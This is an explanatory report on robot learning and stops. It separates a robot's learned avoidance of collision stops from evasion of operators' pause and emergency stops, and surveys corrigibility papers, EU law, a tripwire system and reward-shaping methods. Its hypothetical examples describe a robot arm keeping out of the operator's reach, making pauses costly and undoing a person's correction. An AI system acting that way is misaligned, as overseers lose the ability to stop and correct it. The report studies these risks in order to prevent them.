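# Avoiding protective stops versus evading human oversight in robot learning

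## How robots are stopped and how they learn from it

In robot learning, a machine acquires its behaviour from data or from trial and error instead of from a hand-written program. A robot that learns by trial and error tends to avoid whatever lowers its reward, and being stopped can lower it. Designers want the robot to avoid stops triggered by a collision or too much force. But people also use stops to halt or correct the robot, and if it avoids those, they have less control over it.

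Hazard avoidance means choosing actions because they make a collision, excessive force or other physical harm less likely. Oversight evasion means choosing actions because they make it less likely that a person can or will intervene by stopping the robot, taking over its controls or correcting it. Loss of oversight is a measured fall in people's ability to intervene, whatever caused the robot's behaviour. Unlike the other two terms, it does not depend on why the robot chose its actions, so a robot that only avoids collisions can cause it.

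### Kinds of stop

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) reissued ISO 10218, the international standard for industrial robots, in two parts in February 2025. *Robotics — Safety requirements — Part 1* covers the robot alone, and *Robotics — Safety requirements — Part 2* (2025) covers the finished application, including its tool, workpieces and surrounding machinery. Both parts list the same stopping functions: emergency stop, protective stop and normal stop. Part 1 excludes consumer products, medical robots and service robots open to the public, so someone who trains a household robot can use these terms but does not fall under the standard. In the European Union, the Official Journal listed the 2025 edition on 7 September 2026. A manufacturer who follows it is now presumed to meet the machinery requirements it covers, as IBF Solutions' *The new standards for industrial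 robots* explains.

A safety function triggers a protective stop without anyone having to decide, for instance when the robot exceeds a force limit or a sensor detects a person too close to the arm. In a draft of its robot vocabulary, ISO (2025) defines a protective stop as an interruption that halts motion for safeguarding and "retains the program logic to facilitate a restart".

An emergency stop requires a person to press a red button on a yellow background. The *Safety FAQ* from Universal Robots, a Danish maker of light robot arms, reserves it for emergencies rather than daily use. The normal stop is for ordinary halts, such as the end of a shift, and has to bring the machine to rest safely, e.g. without dropping its load. According to IBF Solutions, the 2025 edition calls for a safety function for the normal stop partly to reduce misuse of the emergency stop. An emergency stop in an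 old production log may therefore record a routine halt, such as a lunch break.

Stop categories are a separate classification from IEC 60204-1, a standard for the electrical equipment of machines, and describe what happens to the drive power. Universal Robots' *Glossary* defines three categories. In category 0, the power goes off at once, each joint brakes as fast as it can, and the arm may leave its programmed path. In category 1, the arm brakes under control along its path and loses power once it stands still. In category 2, it also brakes under control, but the power stays on and the safety controller keeps checking that the arm stays still. Only categories 0 and 1 are allowed for an emergency stop.

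| Stop | Trigger | Who decides | Drive power afterwards | How work resumes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Protective | A safety function, e.g. a force limit or distance sensor | Nobody at the time; designers set the limit beforehand | Often on (category 2), sometimes off | By reset and restart, or automatically once the person has moved away |
| Emergency | The red button | A person | Off (category 0 or 1) | A person releases the button, restores power and restarts |
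| Normal | An ordinary stop control | Usually a person | Depends on the machine | By an ordinary start command |

Whether a protective stop cuts the robot's power varies more than many descriptions suggest. Universal Robots' *Safety Functions Table* lists a category 2 stop (power stays on) when an external protective device triggers it, but a category 0 stop (power is cut immediately) when a joint exceeds its internal torque limit. Doosan Robotics' *Safety-rated Stop Function*, a page from the Korean manufacturer's manual, lets the installer configure a protective stop with or without power. Restart rules also vary. EU-OSHA, the European Union's agency for safety and health at work, says an operator must generally restart the robot deliberately, from outside the shared space. For some methods of working together, however, it describes a robot that resumes as soon as the person has left or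 moved away.

An enabling device is a hand-held switch with three positions. The robot may move only while the operator holds the switch in the middle position, and letting go or squeezing hard stops it. This is an operator stop because a person decides on it, as with the emergency stop or a pause command. Yet on a Universal Robots arm in manual mode, releasing the switch internally triggers the same category 2 stop as an external protective device would. Anyone who trains on logged stops and keeps only the name of the safety function will therefore mix operator stops with automatic ones.

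The terminology is also inconsistent. Universal Robots uses "safeguard stop" for what ISO calls a protective stop, and the company's FAQ reserves "protective stop" for stops that are not safety-related. Yet its glossary applies "protective stop" to the category 0 stop at a safety limit, which is safety-related. A trainer who finds "protective stop" in the log of one of these arms therefore can't tell from the term alone whether the stop was safety-related, and has to look up what triggered it. This report always uses the term in the ISO sense.

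### Limiting force and keeping distance

Power and force limiting allows a person and a moving arm to touch, but keeps the contact below the threshold of injury. On a Universal Robots arm, the controller continuously calculates how much torque each joint can exert while keeping the force at the tool and the elbow within the limit, and it stops the arm before the force exceeds that limit. The ordinary controller then moves the arm back to where it was before the force built up, so the arm is no longer following its program. Part 2 of ISO 10218 contains force and pressure limits for contact with people. The limits for a hand clamped against a surface differ from those for an upper arm pushed aside, because the upper arm can give way. EU-OSHA points out that it usually takes contact to trigger this kind of protective stop. In those cases, the event that the designer wants the robot to avoid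 has already begun when the arm stops.

Speed and separation monitoring aims to stop the arm before any contact. Laser scanners, depth cameras or radar measure where the person is, and the controller compares the distance with a minimum that depends on the speeds of the person and robot, the reaction time of the controls and brakes, and the accuracy of the sensors. If the operator walks towards the arm at 1.6 metres per second and the arm needs 0.4 seconds to react and come to rest, the operator covers 0.64 metres in that time. The designer adds the arm's own travel and a margin for measurement error. If the distance falls below this total, the controller triggers a protective stop. A slower arm needs less room, and EU-OSHA's safety guidance also accepts an alternative path around the person as a way of keeping the distance. But the sensors measure only distance, so the robot makes the same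 stop whether the operator is reaching for a dropped screw or coming over to correct the robot.

### Learning from reward

Reinforcement learning is a family of methods in which a machine improves by trial and error, guided by a numerical score. For example, a robot arm might have to insert parts into a housing. Its computer might receive an observation twenty times a second, consisting of the joint angles, the force at the wrist and a camera image. It responds to each observation with an action, such as a target speed for each joint. The policy is the rule that maps observations to actions. It is now usually a neural network, and training adjusts the network's internal numbers. After each action, a formula written by the designer computes a single number called the reward. The formula might give ten points when a part sits in its hole and deduct a little for every second that passes. An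 episode is one attempt, from the first movement until the part is seated or the time limit is reached.

Training tries to raise the return, which is the sum of the rewards with later ones counting for less. If r₀, r₁, r₂ and so on are the rewards at successive steps, then

return = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

where γ, the discount factor, is a number between 0 and 1. At γ = 0.99 a reward a hundred steps away, five seconds for this arm, still counts for about 37 per cent of its face value.

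The arm cannot know the return in advance, so many algorithms estimate it. The action value, or Q-value, is the return to expect if the arm takes a certain action in a certain situation and follows its policy from then on. These estimates have to fit together from one step to the next:

value of this action = reward now + γ × value of the next action

Whenever experience shows a gap between the two sides, the algorithm moves the left side slightly towards the right, and it makes higher-valued actions more frequent.

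Suppose a stop reduces the reward by one point. At first, only the action immediately before the stop loses value. When the arm reaches the same spot on later attempts, the right-hand side of the equation for the preceding action includes the lowered value, so that action loses value too. If the stop is certain to follow, nothing else affects the reward and γ is 0.9, the last action ends up at −1, the one before it at −0.9 and the one before that at −0.81. The loss spreads backwards until it reaches a point where another action has a higher value, and the policy chooses that action instead.

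This arithmetic does not require a concept of being stopped, or of a button or a person. Anything that regularly precedes the loss acquires the low value, such as a rising force reading or a sleeve at the edge of the camera image. A neural network also extends its estimates to situations that resemble those in its training data, so the arm may keep away from places where nothing ever stopped it. A large network may also represent the operator and the operator's intentions, but avoidance alone is not evidence that it does.

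Stops can reduce a robot's reward even if the designer programs no penalty for them. While the arm stands still, it inserts nothing and accumulates any time penalty the designer has set. An arm that resumes by itself when the operator steps back loses a few seconds, while one that waits for somebody to restore power and restart it may lose minutes. The loss also depends on whether the algorithm treats the stop as a termination, which ends all future reward, or as a truncation, which is an arbitrary cut in the recording. The robot can therefore learn quite different things from two stops that look alike on the factory floor, even if nobody intended it.

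### An arm with two routes

In a hypothetical example, a robot arm at a workbench picks small parts from a tray and inserts them into housings. An operator works beside it, supplying the housings and checking the results. When a part sits crooked, the operator presses a pause button on the arm's wrist to halt it, then guides the arm by hand to the right position. An emergency-stop button on the bench works wherever the arm is, but the operator uses it only in emergencies.

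Two routes lead from the tray to the housing. The short one crosses the bench in front of the operator, who can reach the arm's wrist throughout the movement. The arm may touch a hand or forearm there, in which case the force limit triggers a protective stop. The long route runs behind a fixture, a steel frame that holds the housings in place. Nobody can get a hand in there, so there is no contact, but the operator also cannot press the pause button or guide the arm until it comes out on the other side.

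Early in training, the arm tries both routes. On the short route, it sometimes reaches the force limit, and the operator sometimes pauses it. By the end of training, it takes the long route on almost every insertion, and the parts arrive undamaged but a little later than they would by the short route.

The contacts or the operator's pauses may have lowered the value of the short route. The cause may also be unrelated to either, such as an easier angle of approach from behind the fixture. In each case, the arm makes the same movement and is out of the operator's reach for the same part of it.

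## Deciding which stops a robot may learn to avoid

By taking the long route, the arm at the workbench avoids both the force limit and the operator's pause button. A trainer who only counts stops would take this for progress. Before choosing any reward, the trainer should therefore list everything that can stop the robot and decide for each entry whether anyone would want the robot to avoid it. Three questions settle most entries:

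- What event does the stop guard against?
- When the stop becomes rarer, does that event become rarer too?
- Can a person still intervene as easily as before?

### What fewer stops can mean

Suppose force-limit stops at the workbench fall from ten to one per thousand insertions. If the arm has learned to slow down near the operator's hands, so that it hits them less often and more gently, it has reduced the hazard.

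The stops may also disappear while the hazard remains. If the controller limits force only at the tool and the elbow, an arm that traps a hand under the middle of its forearm may press harder than the limit without triggering a stop, because the same joint torque produces more force closer to the joint. Distance sensors can also have gaps in their coverage, and an arm will tend to move through a gap if it loses less time that way.

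A person's chance to intervene may shrink even as safety improves, as happens behind the fixture. It is better to measure the two changes separately, because a trainer who must label the long route either safe or evasive will miss one of them.

The number of operator stops also does not distinguish a more careful arm from one that is harder to stop. Suppose the operator has a reason to pause the arm in 10 of every 100 insertions and manages to do so in 9 of those 10. If the arm becomes more careful and gives a reason in only 2 insertions, the operator still catches nine in ten, which makes about 2 pauses per 100. If the arm stays as careless as before but spends most of its time out of reach, it still gives 10 reasons, but the operator manages to act on only 2 of them. Pauses fall from 9 to about 2 in both cases. To tell these arms apart, the trainer needs to know how often a reason to intervene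 arises, for instance from inspecting every finished housing, and how often an operator who has a reason can act on it.

### Eight stops at the workbench

| Stop | Event it guards against | How the stop could become rarer while the event does not | Should the robot learn to avoid it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Force limit, contact with a person | Injury to a hand or arm | Contact at a point where the controller does not limit the force | Yes, if a separate measurement confirms fewer and lighter contacts |
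| Force limit, contact with a housing | Broken parts | Long pushes just below the limit | Yes, if fewer parts arrive damaged |
| Workspace boundary | The arm leaves its permitted space | Hardly possible while the position sensors work | Yes |
| Separation monitoring | Collision with a person who comes near | Movement through a gap in the sensors' coverage | Yes, by slowing down; no, by retreating from someone who is coming to intervene |
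| Pause button on the wrist | A crooked part, or anything else the operator wants to correct | Work behind the fixture | No; pauses should become rarer only because the work improves |
| Emergency stop | Danger that a person notices | Work where nobody can see the danger or reach the button | No; the robot should avoid the danger itself |
| Release of the enabling switch | Unwanted movement in manual mode | Good behaviour only while someone holds the switch | No |
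| Normal stop | None; it ends a shift or a batch | Drawn-out tasks that make the operator wait | No |

It is fine for stops with a "no" entry to become less frequent. If the arm learns to keep clear of hands, its operator will press the emergency button less often, which is harmless. The trainer should object only if the robot reduces the presses in some way other than removing the reasons for them.

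The list also has to describe stops by their cause, not by the name of the button. If people use the emergency stop just to pause a robot for lunch, learning to avoid those stops would make the robot no safer, and it might learn to keep working when people want it to stop.

### When the person at risk is also the supervisor

Separation monitoring is the hardest entry in the table because the arm might injure a person who walks up to it, and that person may also be about to correct it.

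ISO's *Robots and robotic devices* (2016), the specification for collaborative robots better known as ISO/TS 15066, covers separation monitoring alongside hand guiding and force limiting. In simplified form, the protective distance is a sum:

distance = vₕ(tᵣ + t_b) + vᵣtᵣ + b + c + z

Here vₕ is the person's speed towards the arm, and vᵣ is the arm's speed towards the person. The controls take time tᵣ to react, and the arm then takes time t_b to brake, covering the distance b. The allowance c is for how far a hand can reach in before the sensor detects it, and z is for errors in measuring where the person and the arm are.

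In the earlier example, the first term was 0.64 metres (1.6 metres per second for 0.4 seconds). If 0.1 seconds of that time is reaction time and the arm moves towards the operator at 1 metre per second, it travels 0.10 metres before braking and another 0.15 metres while braking evenly to a standstill. Adding 0.15 metres for the reaching hand and 0.06 metres for measurement error gives a protective distance of 1.10 metres.

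An operator can reach about 0.7 metres, so at full speed the arm stops before the operator can touch it. An operator who wants to correct the arm can walk up until it stops, then press the pause button or take hold of the wrist. The protective stop is automatic, but it has become the first step of an intervention. If the arm learns to back away whenever the distance between them approaches 1.10 metres, it avoids the collision just as well as before, but it no longer stops for the operator, and its wrist stays out of reach as long as it has room to retreat.

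Slowing down also reduces separation stops, but the operator can still reach the arm. At 0.25 metres per second and with the same braking force, the arm comes to rest 0.175 seconds after the sensor reacts. In that time the operator covers 0.28 metres and the arm about 0.03. Adding the same 0.21 metres of allowances gives a protective distance of roughly 0.52 metres. The operator can now walk up to the slowly moving arm and press the button on its wrist without triggering the protective stop.

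These figures are illustrative, and a longer braking time or a less accurate sensor could make even the slow arm's distance greater than the operator's reach. Designers can reduce the problem by adding a pause control on the bench or on a hand-held device. If the arm retreated, the operator still couldn't guide it by hand but could pause it.

### Operator stops near a collision, and false alarms

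Suppose an operator sees the arm swinging towards a colleague's head and hits the emergency button. The log records one stop, but it combines two events, a near-collision and a human intervention. The robot should learn to avoid near-collisions without learning that the button, or the presence of someone who might press it, is bad.

If the colleague's position was recorded, the trainer can judge the near-collision from distance and speed, whether or not anyone pressed the stop button. This is harder if the operator noticed a danger that no sensor recorded, because the button press is then the only evidence of it. But using button presses to measure danger makes supervised runs look more dangerous than unsupervised ones. One remedy is to have someone review recordings of both kinds of run, including those in which nobody intervened, and mark dangerous movements by the same criteria, so that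 the robot gains nothing by moving dangerously when nobody is watching.

False alarms from sensors and false alarms from people call for different treatment. If a laser scanner stops a robot arm because of a swinging cable, the stop prevents no harm. An arm that learns to avoid such stops may just take a small detour, but it may also learn to move in a way that the scanner detects poorly, which would matter when a person stands where the cable was. Repairing the sensor is safer than letting the policy adapt to it.

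An operator may also pause the arm by mistake, for example because a part looks crooked from one side. Such pauses waste time and prevent no damage, but the trainer usually identifies the mistake only afterwards, and a robot that avoids mistaken pauses by staying out of reach also avoids justified ones. Better lighting or a display of the measured part position would reduce the mistakes without changing the operator's control.

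### A robot that backs away from people

*Tripwire* (Chen, Zong and colleagues, 2026) describes a robot that stops when someone comes too close and may then move away. The robot's own software writes the rule for when to stop. A pretrained policy controls the movements, and a large model that processes images and text, called the agent, decides what the policy should do next. Each decision takes seconds, and a person can step into the robot's path in the meantime. With every command, the agent therefore writes a short Python program, the tripwire, that runs alongside the policy. About twice a second, the tripwire uses a smaller, faster model to locate the person and combines the result with depth measurements. If the tripwire fires, the system halts the robot at once and only then calls the agent, which may wait, move the robot or resume work under a rewritten tripwire.

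In one episode a person mops past the robot. The tripwire fires when the person comes within 0.3 metres of the base, and the agent backs the robot out of the way before continuing. No part of this system learns from reward, but a robot trained to avoid contact could learn the same behaviour.

Chen and colleagues tested the system in 168 simulated kitchen scenes in which a person blocks the robot's path, moves an object it needs, changes something such as a fridge door or a tap, or works close by. Any contact with the person counted as failure. The strongest of four policies touched the person in 86 scenes when it ran alone, in 66 with a comparison system that consulted the same agent only between actions, and in 32 with the tripwire system. Task success was 38.7 per cent with tripwires and 31.0 per cent in the comparison system. In a further test, a real arm had to hang up mugs and towels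 while one of the researchers got in its way or moved the object. The tripwire system succeeded in 25 of 40 trials, the comparison system in 5 and the policy alone in 1.

Another test used a fixed rule that kept the robot still whenever the person was within 0.6 metres. In the 150 scenes that at least one method could solve without a person present, this rule avoided contact in 86.0 per cent of episodes, compared with 81.3 per cent for the rewritten tripwires. But under this rule the robot completed only 16.1 per cent of its tasks. A fixed tripwire that the agent wrote at the start and could not change avoided contact in only 61.3 per cent of episodes. The choice of agent also affected contact. In a sample of 40 scenes, the robot touched the person in 17 with Claude Opus 5.5 as the agent and in 9 with GPT-6.1-sol.

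These results are good evidence that tripwires reduce contact, at least in a simulation where the person has no solid body and the physics pauses while the models compute. They do not show whether a person could still stop or correct the robot, because nobody in the scenes tries to. The benchmark treats anything the person does to the task as a disturbance, so if the person changes the state of a fixture, the robot has to restore it or adjust its plan. Suppose somebody in a real kitchen turns off the tap because the sink is overflowing. The benchmark's rules would allow the robot to turn the tap back on, overriding the person's correction.

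How much a retreat at 0.3 metres reduces a person's control depends on how much time they have before it and where the controls are. On the real arm, the agent took an average of 4.3 seconds to decide, and the arm stood still while it did. A mobile robot with the same delay would stand still beside an approaching person for about four seconds, which is long enough for them to press a button on its body but hardly long enough to guide its arm. Speeding up the agent would shorten this time and could reduce oversight in a way that contact statistics would not show. The rule that holds the robot still near people best preserves their access, but the robot completes so few tasks under this rule that training for task success would work against it.

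A robot may back away from a person who is only mopping the floor. If the person is reaching for the robot's controls, the robot should hold still, or there should be another stop control that works from any distance.

### Removing the reason for a stop or preventing it

Some demands in the literature on shutting down AI systems seem to forbid more than this. Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015), in *Corrigibility*, call a system corrigible if it cooperates with what its creators regard as a corrective intervention. They ask for at least four things: the system tolerates or assists attempts to alter it or turn it off, does not manipulate or deceive its programmers, tends to repair broken safety measures or at least report the failure, and preserves the programmers' ability to correct it, even as it changes itself or builds new systems.

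For the simpler case of a shutdown button, they set five requirements for the utility function, which the agent tries to maximise. The function must make the agent shut down when somebody presses the button. It must give the agent no incentive to prevent the press, and none to cause it. The agent should build other agents only if they also obey shutdown commands. In all other respects, it should pursue its normal goal.

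Thornley (2024), in *The shutdown problem*, summarizes this as three requirements: the agent shuts down when someone presses the shutdown button, does not try to prevent or cause the button press, and otherwise pursues its goals competently.

A robot that learns to insert parts straight makes the operator less likely to press pause. On the account given by Soares and colleagues, lowering the chance of a press is not objectionable in itself, so this need not breach the ban on preventing the press. They describe one form of manipulation in which the agent chooses an action that makes a press less likely, even though the action would serve its normal goal less well than the default if nobody pressed the button. If the reward counts only parts per hour, the detour behind the fixture fits this description, but so does a slower insertion that seats the part properly. They note that the description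 is neither necessary nor sufficient for manipulation. Their example of a harmless action that fits it is an agent taking extra trouble to make a new subagent corrigible, which helps convince the programmers that the agent itself is corrigible.

Thornley's definitions give a sharper test. He considers an agent with three options: Leave, Prevent and Cause. Under Leave, people have total control over the button and press it with probability g. Prevent lowers the probability to f, Cause raises it to h, and both challenge human control. His first theorem assumes that these choices change only the probability of a press, not what happens after the button is or isn't pressed. An arm that covers the pause button with its gripper comes close to Prevent, because it reduces presses but leaves the parts just as crooked. An arm that inserts more carefully changes the parts themselves and leaves the operator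 in full control of the button, so it is still choosing Leave, though with a lower g. The long route mixes the two, because it changes how often the arm hits a hand, which Thornley's simple setting excludes, and also puts the button out of reach.

Carey and Everitt (2023), in *Human Control*, propose conditions that an evaluator can test from behaviour, without access to the system's internals:

- *Obedience*: if a person requests shutdown, the system shuts down with certainty.
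- *Vigilance*: the person requests shutdown whenever letting the system continue has a lower expected value than stopping it, given what the person knows.
- *Caution*: in expectation, shutting the system down leaves the person no worse off than a neutral baseline.

The arm behind the fixture passes the obedience test, since it would pause if anyone could press the button, but it fails the vigilance test if the operator sees a part going in crooked and has no way to pause the arm. Careful insertion passes both tests, because the operator still pauses the arm whenever there is a reason to. Carey and Everitt also allow a vigilant person to request more stops than necessary, so an occasional mistaken pause is not a failure of oversight.

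They add caution because a system could otherwise make stopping it so disruptive that a sensible person would leave it running. A robot arm at a workbench could do this by learning to hold several loose parts at once, so that any pause scatters them. The arm would obey every pause, but the operator would hesitate to press the button.

Vigilance has a weakness for this purpose because it depends on what the operator knows. An operator who cannot see behind the steel fixture, and who knows that most insertions go well, may be right to let the arm continue. This operator meets the definition of vigilant even while a part is going in crooked. The trainer therefore needs to record what the operator can see as well as reach.

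In *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, Thorstad (2026) objects to stating the demands without regard to circumstances, because different circumstances may call for different shutdown behaviour. In his version, an agent should shut down on request in certain circumstances C, should not try to prevent such requests in C, and should otherwise pursue its goals competently. Because he is concerned with existential catastrophe, he defines C as situations in which the agent's actions would lead to one. He also drops the ban on causing a shutdown, because he does not assume it is bad for an agent to encourage its own shutdown when it is about to do serious harm.

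His proposal fits the stop table, which already classifies each stop by its circumstances. But C has to be much wider at a workbench than in his paper, since an operator should be able to pause the arm because of a crooked part. The designer also has to fix C in advance. If the robot used its own estimate to decide whether a pause was warranted, the operator would lose control just when that estimate was wrong, and correcting such errors is one of the main uses of the button.

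Dropping the ban on causing stops is reasonable as long as the robot gains nothing from the stop itself. An arm that halts and signals for help when a part jams is useful. Soares and colleagues introduced the ban because an agent that places too much value on having its shutdown button pressed might deliberately do harm so that people press it. An arm rewarded for every request for help could learn to jam parts for the same reason.

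A robot can therefore learn to avoid the conditions that justify a stop without breaking the rule against preventing people from pressing the stop control, provided that the bad event really becomes rarer and a person who wanted to stop the robot could still notice the reason, reach the control and stop it at least as easily as before. The robot's incentives are a separate question, because two robots can meet these conditions for quite different reasons.

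### What EU law requires

Annex III of the European Union's Machinery Regulation (2023/1230) requires a normal stop control that brings the machine safely to rest, has priority over the start controls and cuts the power once movement has ended. Where work requires a stop that leaves the power on, the control system must monitor and maintain the standstill. Emergency stops must be quickly accessible and work in every operating mode, except on hand-held machines and where such a device would not reduce the risk. They may back up other safeguards but not replace them. Nothing may impede an automatic or manual stop, or keep the machine from stopping once someone has given the command.

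Most of these provisions concern the controls and what happens after a command. They hardly address a machine that has learned to make the command less likely. The arm on the long route could probably satisfy them because its emergency button is on the bench, even though the operator can't pause or guide the arm while it is behind the fixture.

The regulation is stricter for machines whose behaviour changes as they learn. They may not act beyond their defined task and movement space, and it must be possible "at all times to correct" them in order to maintain their inherent safety. This comes closer to protecting intervention, but only for the sake of safety. It would cover a dangerous movement behind the fixture, but probably not a crooked part.

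The manufacturer also has to set the limits of the safety functions in the risk assessment. Neither the machine nor its operators may change settings or rules, including during learning, if the change could lead to a hazardous situation. A robot may therefore learn to stay below a force limit, but not to raise it. This requirement would be an obstacle to using a tripwire as a safety function. The template that Chen and colleagues give their agent reduces the permitted distance from 0.6 to 0.3 metres once a person has stood still for five seconds, and the agent can rewrite the rule at every turn. The manufacturer would have to show that no rewrite could create a hazard. According to the European Parliament's *Regulation on machinery products* summary, an outside body has to assess any safety component that relies on machine learning and continues to change.

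The regulation requires autonomous mobile machines to have, where relevant, a supervisory function that lets a person remotely stop or restart them or send them to a safe position. The function may allow these actions only while the supervisor can see the machine's movement and working area, directly or by camera. A delivery robot that learned to prefer aisles without cameras would therefore disable its own remote stop by driving there. The regulation also bars the machine from operating when the supervisory function is inactive. Together, these rules suggest that the robot should halt when it drives out of view, though the regulation does not state this explicitly.

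Article 14 of the EU AI Act is broader. It applies to systems the Act classes as high-risk, so a manufacturer first has to check whether the current text puts a given robot in that class. People must be able to oversee such a system effectively while it is in use. To the extent appropriate and proportionate, they must be able to disregard or override its output and interrupt it with a stop button or a similar procedure that halts it in a safe state. If the supervisor could seldom reach the stop button in time, oversight would be hard to call effective, even if the robot obeyed every press.

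## Training a robot to avoid collision and force-limit stops

The arm at the workbench should learn to hit hands and housings less often and less hard, so its training has to discourage such contacts. The simplest method subtracts a fixed penalty from the reward for each stop. Other methods cut off future reward after a violation, or set a limit on violations and let the algorithm find the penalty that enforces it. A safety shield is a controller outside the policy that replaces an unsafe action with a verified safe one. It can stop the robot regardless of what the policy has learned.

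### A fixed penalty for each stop

Suppose the arm earns ten points per seated part and loses half a point per second. It can take the short route fast (4 seconds, with a force-limit stop in 5 of 100 insertions), take it slowly (5 seconds, 1 stop in 100) or go behind the fixture (6 seconds, no stops). If we ignore the time lost in the stops themselves, a penalty of P points per stop gives these average costs per insertion:

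- fast: 2 + 0.05P
- slow: 2.5 + 0.01P
- behind the fixture: 3

Below P = 12.5, the fast movement scores best, so the penalty doesn't change the arm's behavior. Between 12.5 and 50, the arm slows down, as the designer wants. Above 50, it takes the detour every time. The designer seldom knows these thresholds in advance, because they depend on stop rates that change as the robot learns.

The range of useful penalties can be narrow. In *Reducing Safety Interventions in Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Thumm, Pelat and Althoff (2023) varied the penalty for a simulated robot that drives to buttons among moving obstacles, while a shield brakes it whenever a collision is possible. With a penalty of −0.01 per intervention, the robot relied on the shield as much as it did without one, but at −0.1 it learned to avoid the shield above all else. They report that such penalties often either leave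 the number of interventions unchanged or drastically reduce performance. These two values are of little use for other tasks, because a penalty's effect depends on the size of the other rewards.

A fixed penalty is also the same for a touch just above the limit as for a hard blow, and the robot learns nothing from a force just below the limit. Recent methods make the penalty grow with the force. *Constraint-Grounded Reinforcement Learning for Variable Impedance Control in Contact-Rich Robotic Insertion* (2026) trains a peg-inserting robot with a smooth penalty that begins at a set fraction of the force limit. In *Learning Reflexive Behavior for Contact-Rich Manipulation* (2026), the robot loses 0.02 points for each newton between the average contact force and a target, and another 0.02 for each newton above the limit. The target is at least 1 newton below the limit. With a limit of 20 newtons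 and a target of 19, the robot loses 0.12 + 0.10 = 0.22 points for a contact at 25 newtons. This penalty depends on the contact force, whether or not a stop follows.

*ContactRL* (2025) describes a robot that has to touch a person gently, with a force limit of 50 newtons. When the reward covered only reaching the target, the robot exceeded the limit in 52 per cent of attempts. Adding a force term to the reward reduced this to 13 per cent without lengthening the task. Adding further terms for jerky movement and for the approach to the person reduced it to 0.2 per cent and brought the median peak force below 10 newtons. This version also had the fastest safe completion time. But when the researchers gave the force term too much weight, the robot's movements became overly conservative.

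### Ending the episode at a violation

The trainer can end the episode when the robot does something dangerous, instead of subtracting points. The robot then loses the points it could still have earned, and the trainer doesn't have to choose a penalty. This works only if continuing would earn the robot more points than stopping.

Duburcq, Schramm and colleagues (2022), in *Reactive Stepping for Humanoid Robots using Reinforcement Learning*, used this method on Atalante, an exoskeleton that carries people who cannot walk. They trained it in simulation to keep its balance under pushes of up to 800 newtons. An episode ended if any of the following happened:

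- The pelvis sank below 0.3 metres or tilted too far.
- The feet came within 2 centimetres of each other.
- A joint hit its mechanical end stop faster than 0.6 radians per second.
- The exoskeleton drifted or turned too far within 20 seconds.
- Its joints stayed away from the reference posture for 4 seconds.
- The motors drew more than 3 kilowatts.

A designer can choose precisely which joint impacts end an episode. Duburcq and colleagues ended it only when a joint hit its end stop fast enough to injure the user or damage the machine. Slow contact is merely inconvenient, and banning all contact would have forced the joints to keep a margin that makes falls harder to prevent.

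They also kept every reward positive by converting each error into a score between 0 and 1. They warn that without positive rewards, the robot tends to end its episodes on purpose. For example, a robot might receive a reward of −1 per step until it reaches its goal. With a discount factor of 0.99, its total reward is about −63 over 100 steps without success and about −33 if it reaches the goal after 40 steps. If a collision at the tenth step ends all future reward, the total is only about −10, so the robot does best by crashing early.

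In *Provably Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning for Robotic Manipulation in Human Environments*, Thumm and Althoff (2022) used such a reward and ended episodes at a collision. Without a shield, their robot collided often, but the incentive to end episodes early may not have been the reason, since a large extra penalty for collisions did not help. A trainer can remove this incentive by adding a constant bonus for every step. The workbench arm loses points each second, so it needs such a bonus before its trainer ends episodes at a hard contact.

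A robot can become too careful even when its rewards are positive. Duburcq and colleagues found that rewarding the Atalante exoskeleton for a normal standing posture did not work, because preparing for the next push preserved more future reward than the robot earned by standing normally. The condition on the reference posture solved this by letting the exoskeleton deviate widely to recover from a push but requiring it to return within 4 seconds.

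Training without the safety conditions was faster, but Duburcq and colleagues judged the resulting policy too dangerous for the real exoskeleton. They point out that termination conditions complement strict safety guarantees during operation but cannot replace them. A policy that rarely caused a violation in simulation may still cause one when a patient is wearing the exoskeleton.

### Constraints as Terminations

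Ending the episode at every violation becomes impractical when a robot has dozens of limits. At the start of training it always exceeds one of them, so it never earns a reward from which it could learn. Chane-Sane, Leziart and colleagues (2024), in *CaT*, short for Constraints as Terminations, replaced the abrupt end with a probability that grows with the size of the violation. The probability is

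δ = maxᵢ [pᵢ × min(1, excessᵢ / worstᵢ)]

For each limit i, the excess is the amount by which the robot exceeds it, or zero if it stays below. The worst value is a moving average of the largest recent excess, and pᵢ is the highest probability that the designer allows for this limit. The algorithm takes the largest result across all limits and calculates

value now = (1 − δ) × (reward now + γ × value of the next situation)

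The simulation itself carries on, so the robot can still learn how to get back within its limits. In code, the method only multiplies the reward by 1 − δ and replaces the yes-or-no signal for the end of an episode with δ. (One sentence in the paper says to multiply by δ, but its pseudocode has the correct factor.)

Suppose a robot's foot hits the ground with 60 newtons, 10 over the limit of 50, and the worst recent excess is 40. With p = 1, this gives a probability of 10/40 = 0.25. A motor also exceeds its limit of 3 newton metres by 0.2, and with a worst recent excess of 0.8 and p = 0.25, this gives 0.0625. The larger number counts, so δ is 0.25, and the points the robot can expect from here on fall from 8 to 6. The method becomes stricter as the robot improves. Once the worst recent excess has fallen to 10 newtons, the same impact gives δ = 1 and the robot loses all 8 points.

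Chane-Sane and colleagues set p to 1 for hard limits, such as foot impacts and collisions of the knees or body. For soft limits, including motor torque, they raised p from 0.05 to 0.25 during training. They tested the method on Solo-12, a light four-legged robot. On flat ground in simulation, the robot exceeded its torque limit 0.5 per cent of the time, compared with 8 per cent under a competing method that also earned less reward. The robot learned nothing when every limit was hard or when any violation ended all reward.

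The real robot then attempted four obstacles, 40 times each. It climbed stairs from the front every time, managed the slope in 97.5 per cent of attempts and climbed a platform as high as its own body in 77.5 per cent. It climbed the stairs sideways in only 42.5 per cent of attempts. On average, it exceeded its torque limits 0.5 per cent of the time.

Other researchers have since applied the method to different machines. *Learning Safety-Constrained Whole-Body Loco-Manipulation for Lunar Surface Operations* (2026) notes that, because δ depends only on the worst violation, a robot that already exceeds one limit incurs no further penalty for exceeding another to a lesser degree. *Phase-Gated Constrained Reinforcement Learning for End-to-End Capture and Detumbling of Non-Cooperative Targets* (2026) treats this as an advantage, since designers can add limits without retuning the others. It could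 be a problem at a workbench, where an arm already straining a motor would incur no further penalty for also pressing lightly on a hand. *Stochastic Decision Horizons for Survival-Based Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2026) offers an alternative in which violations compound. If each of two violations alone would leave 80 per cent of future reward, both together leave 64 per cent.

### A limit on stops instead of a penalty

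Constrained reinforcement learning lets the designer state how many stops are acceptable. The algorithm then maximises

return − λ × (stops − limit)

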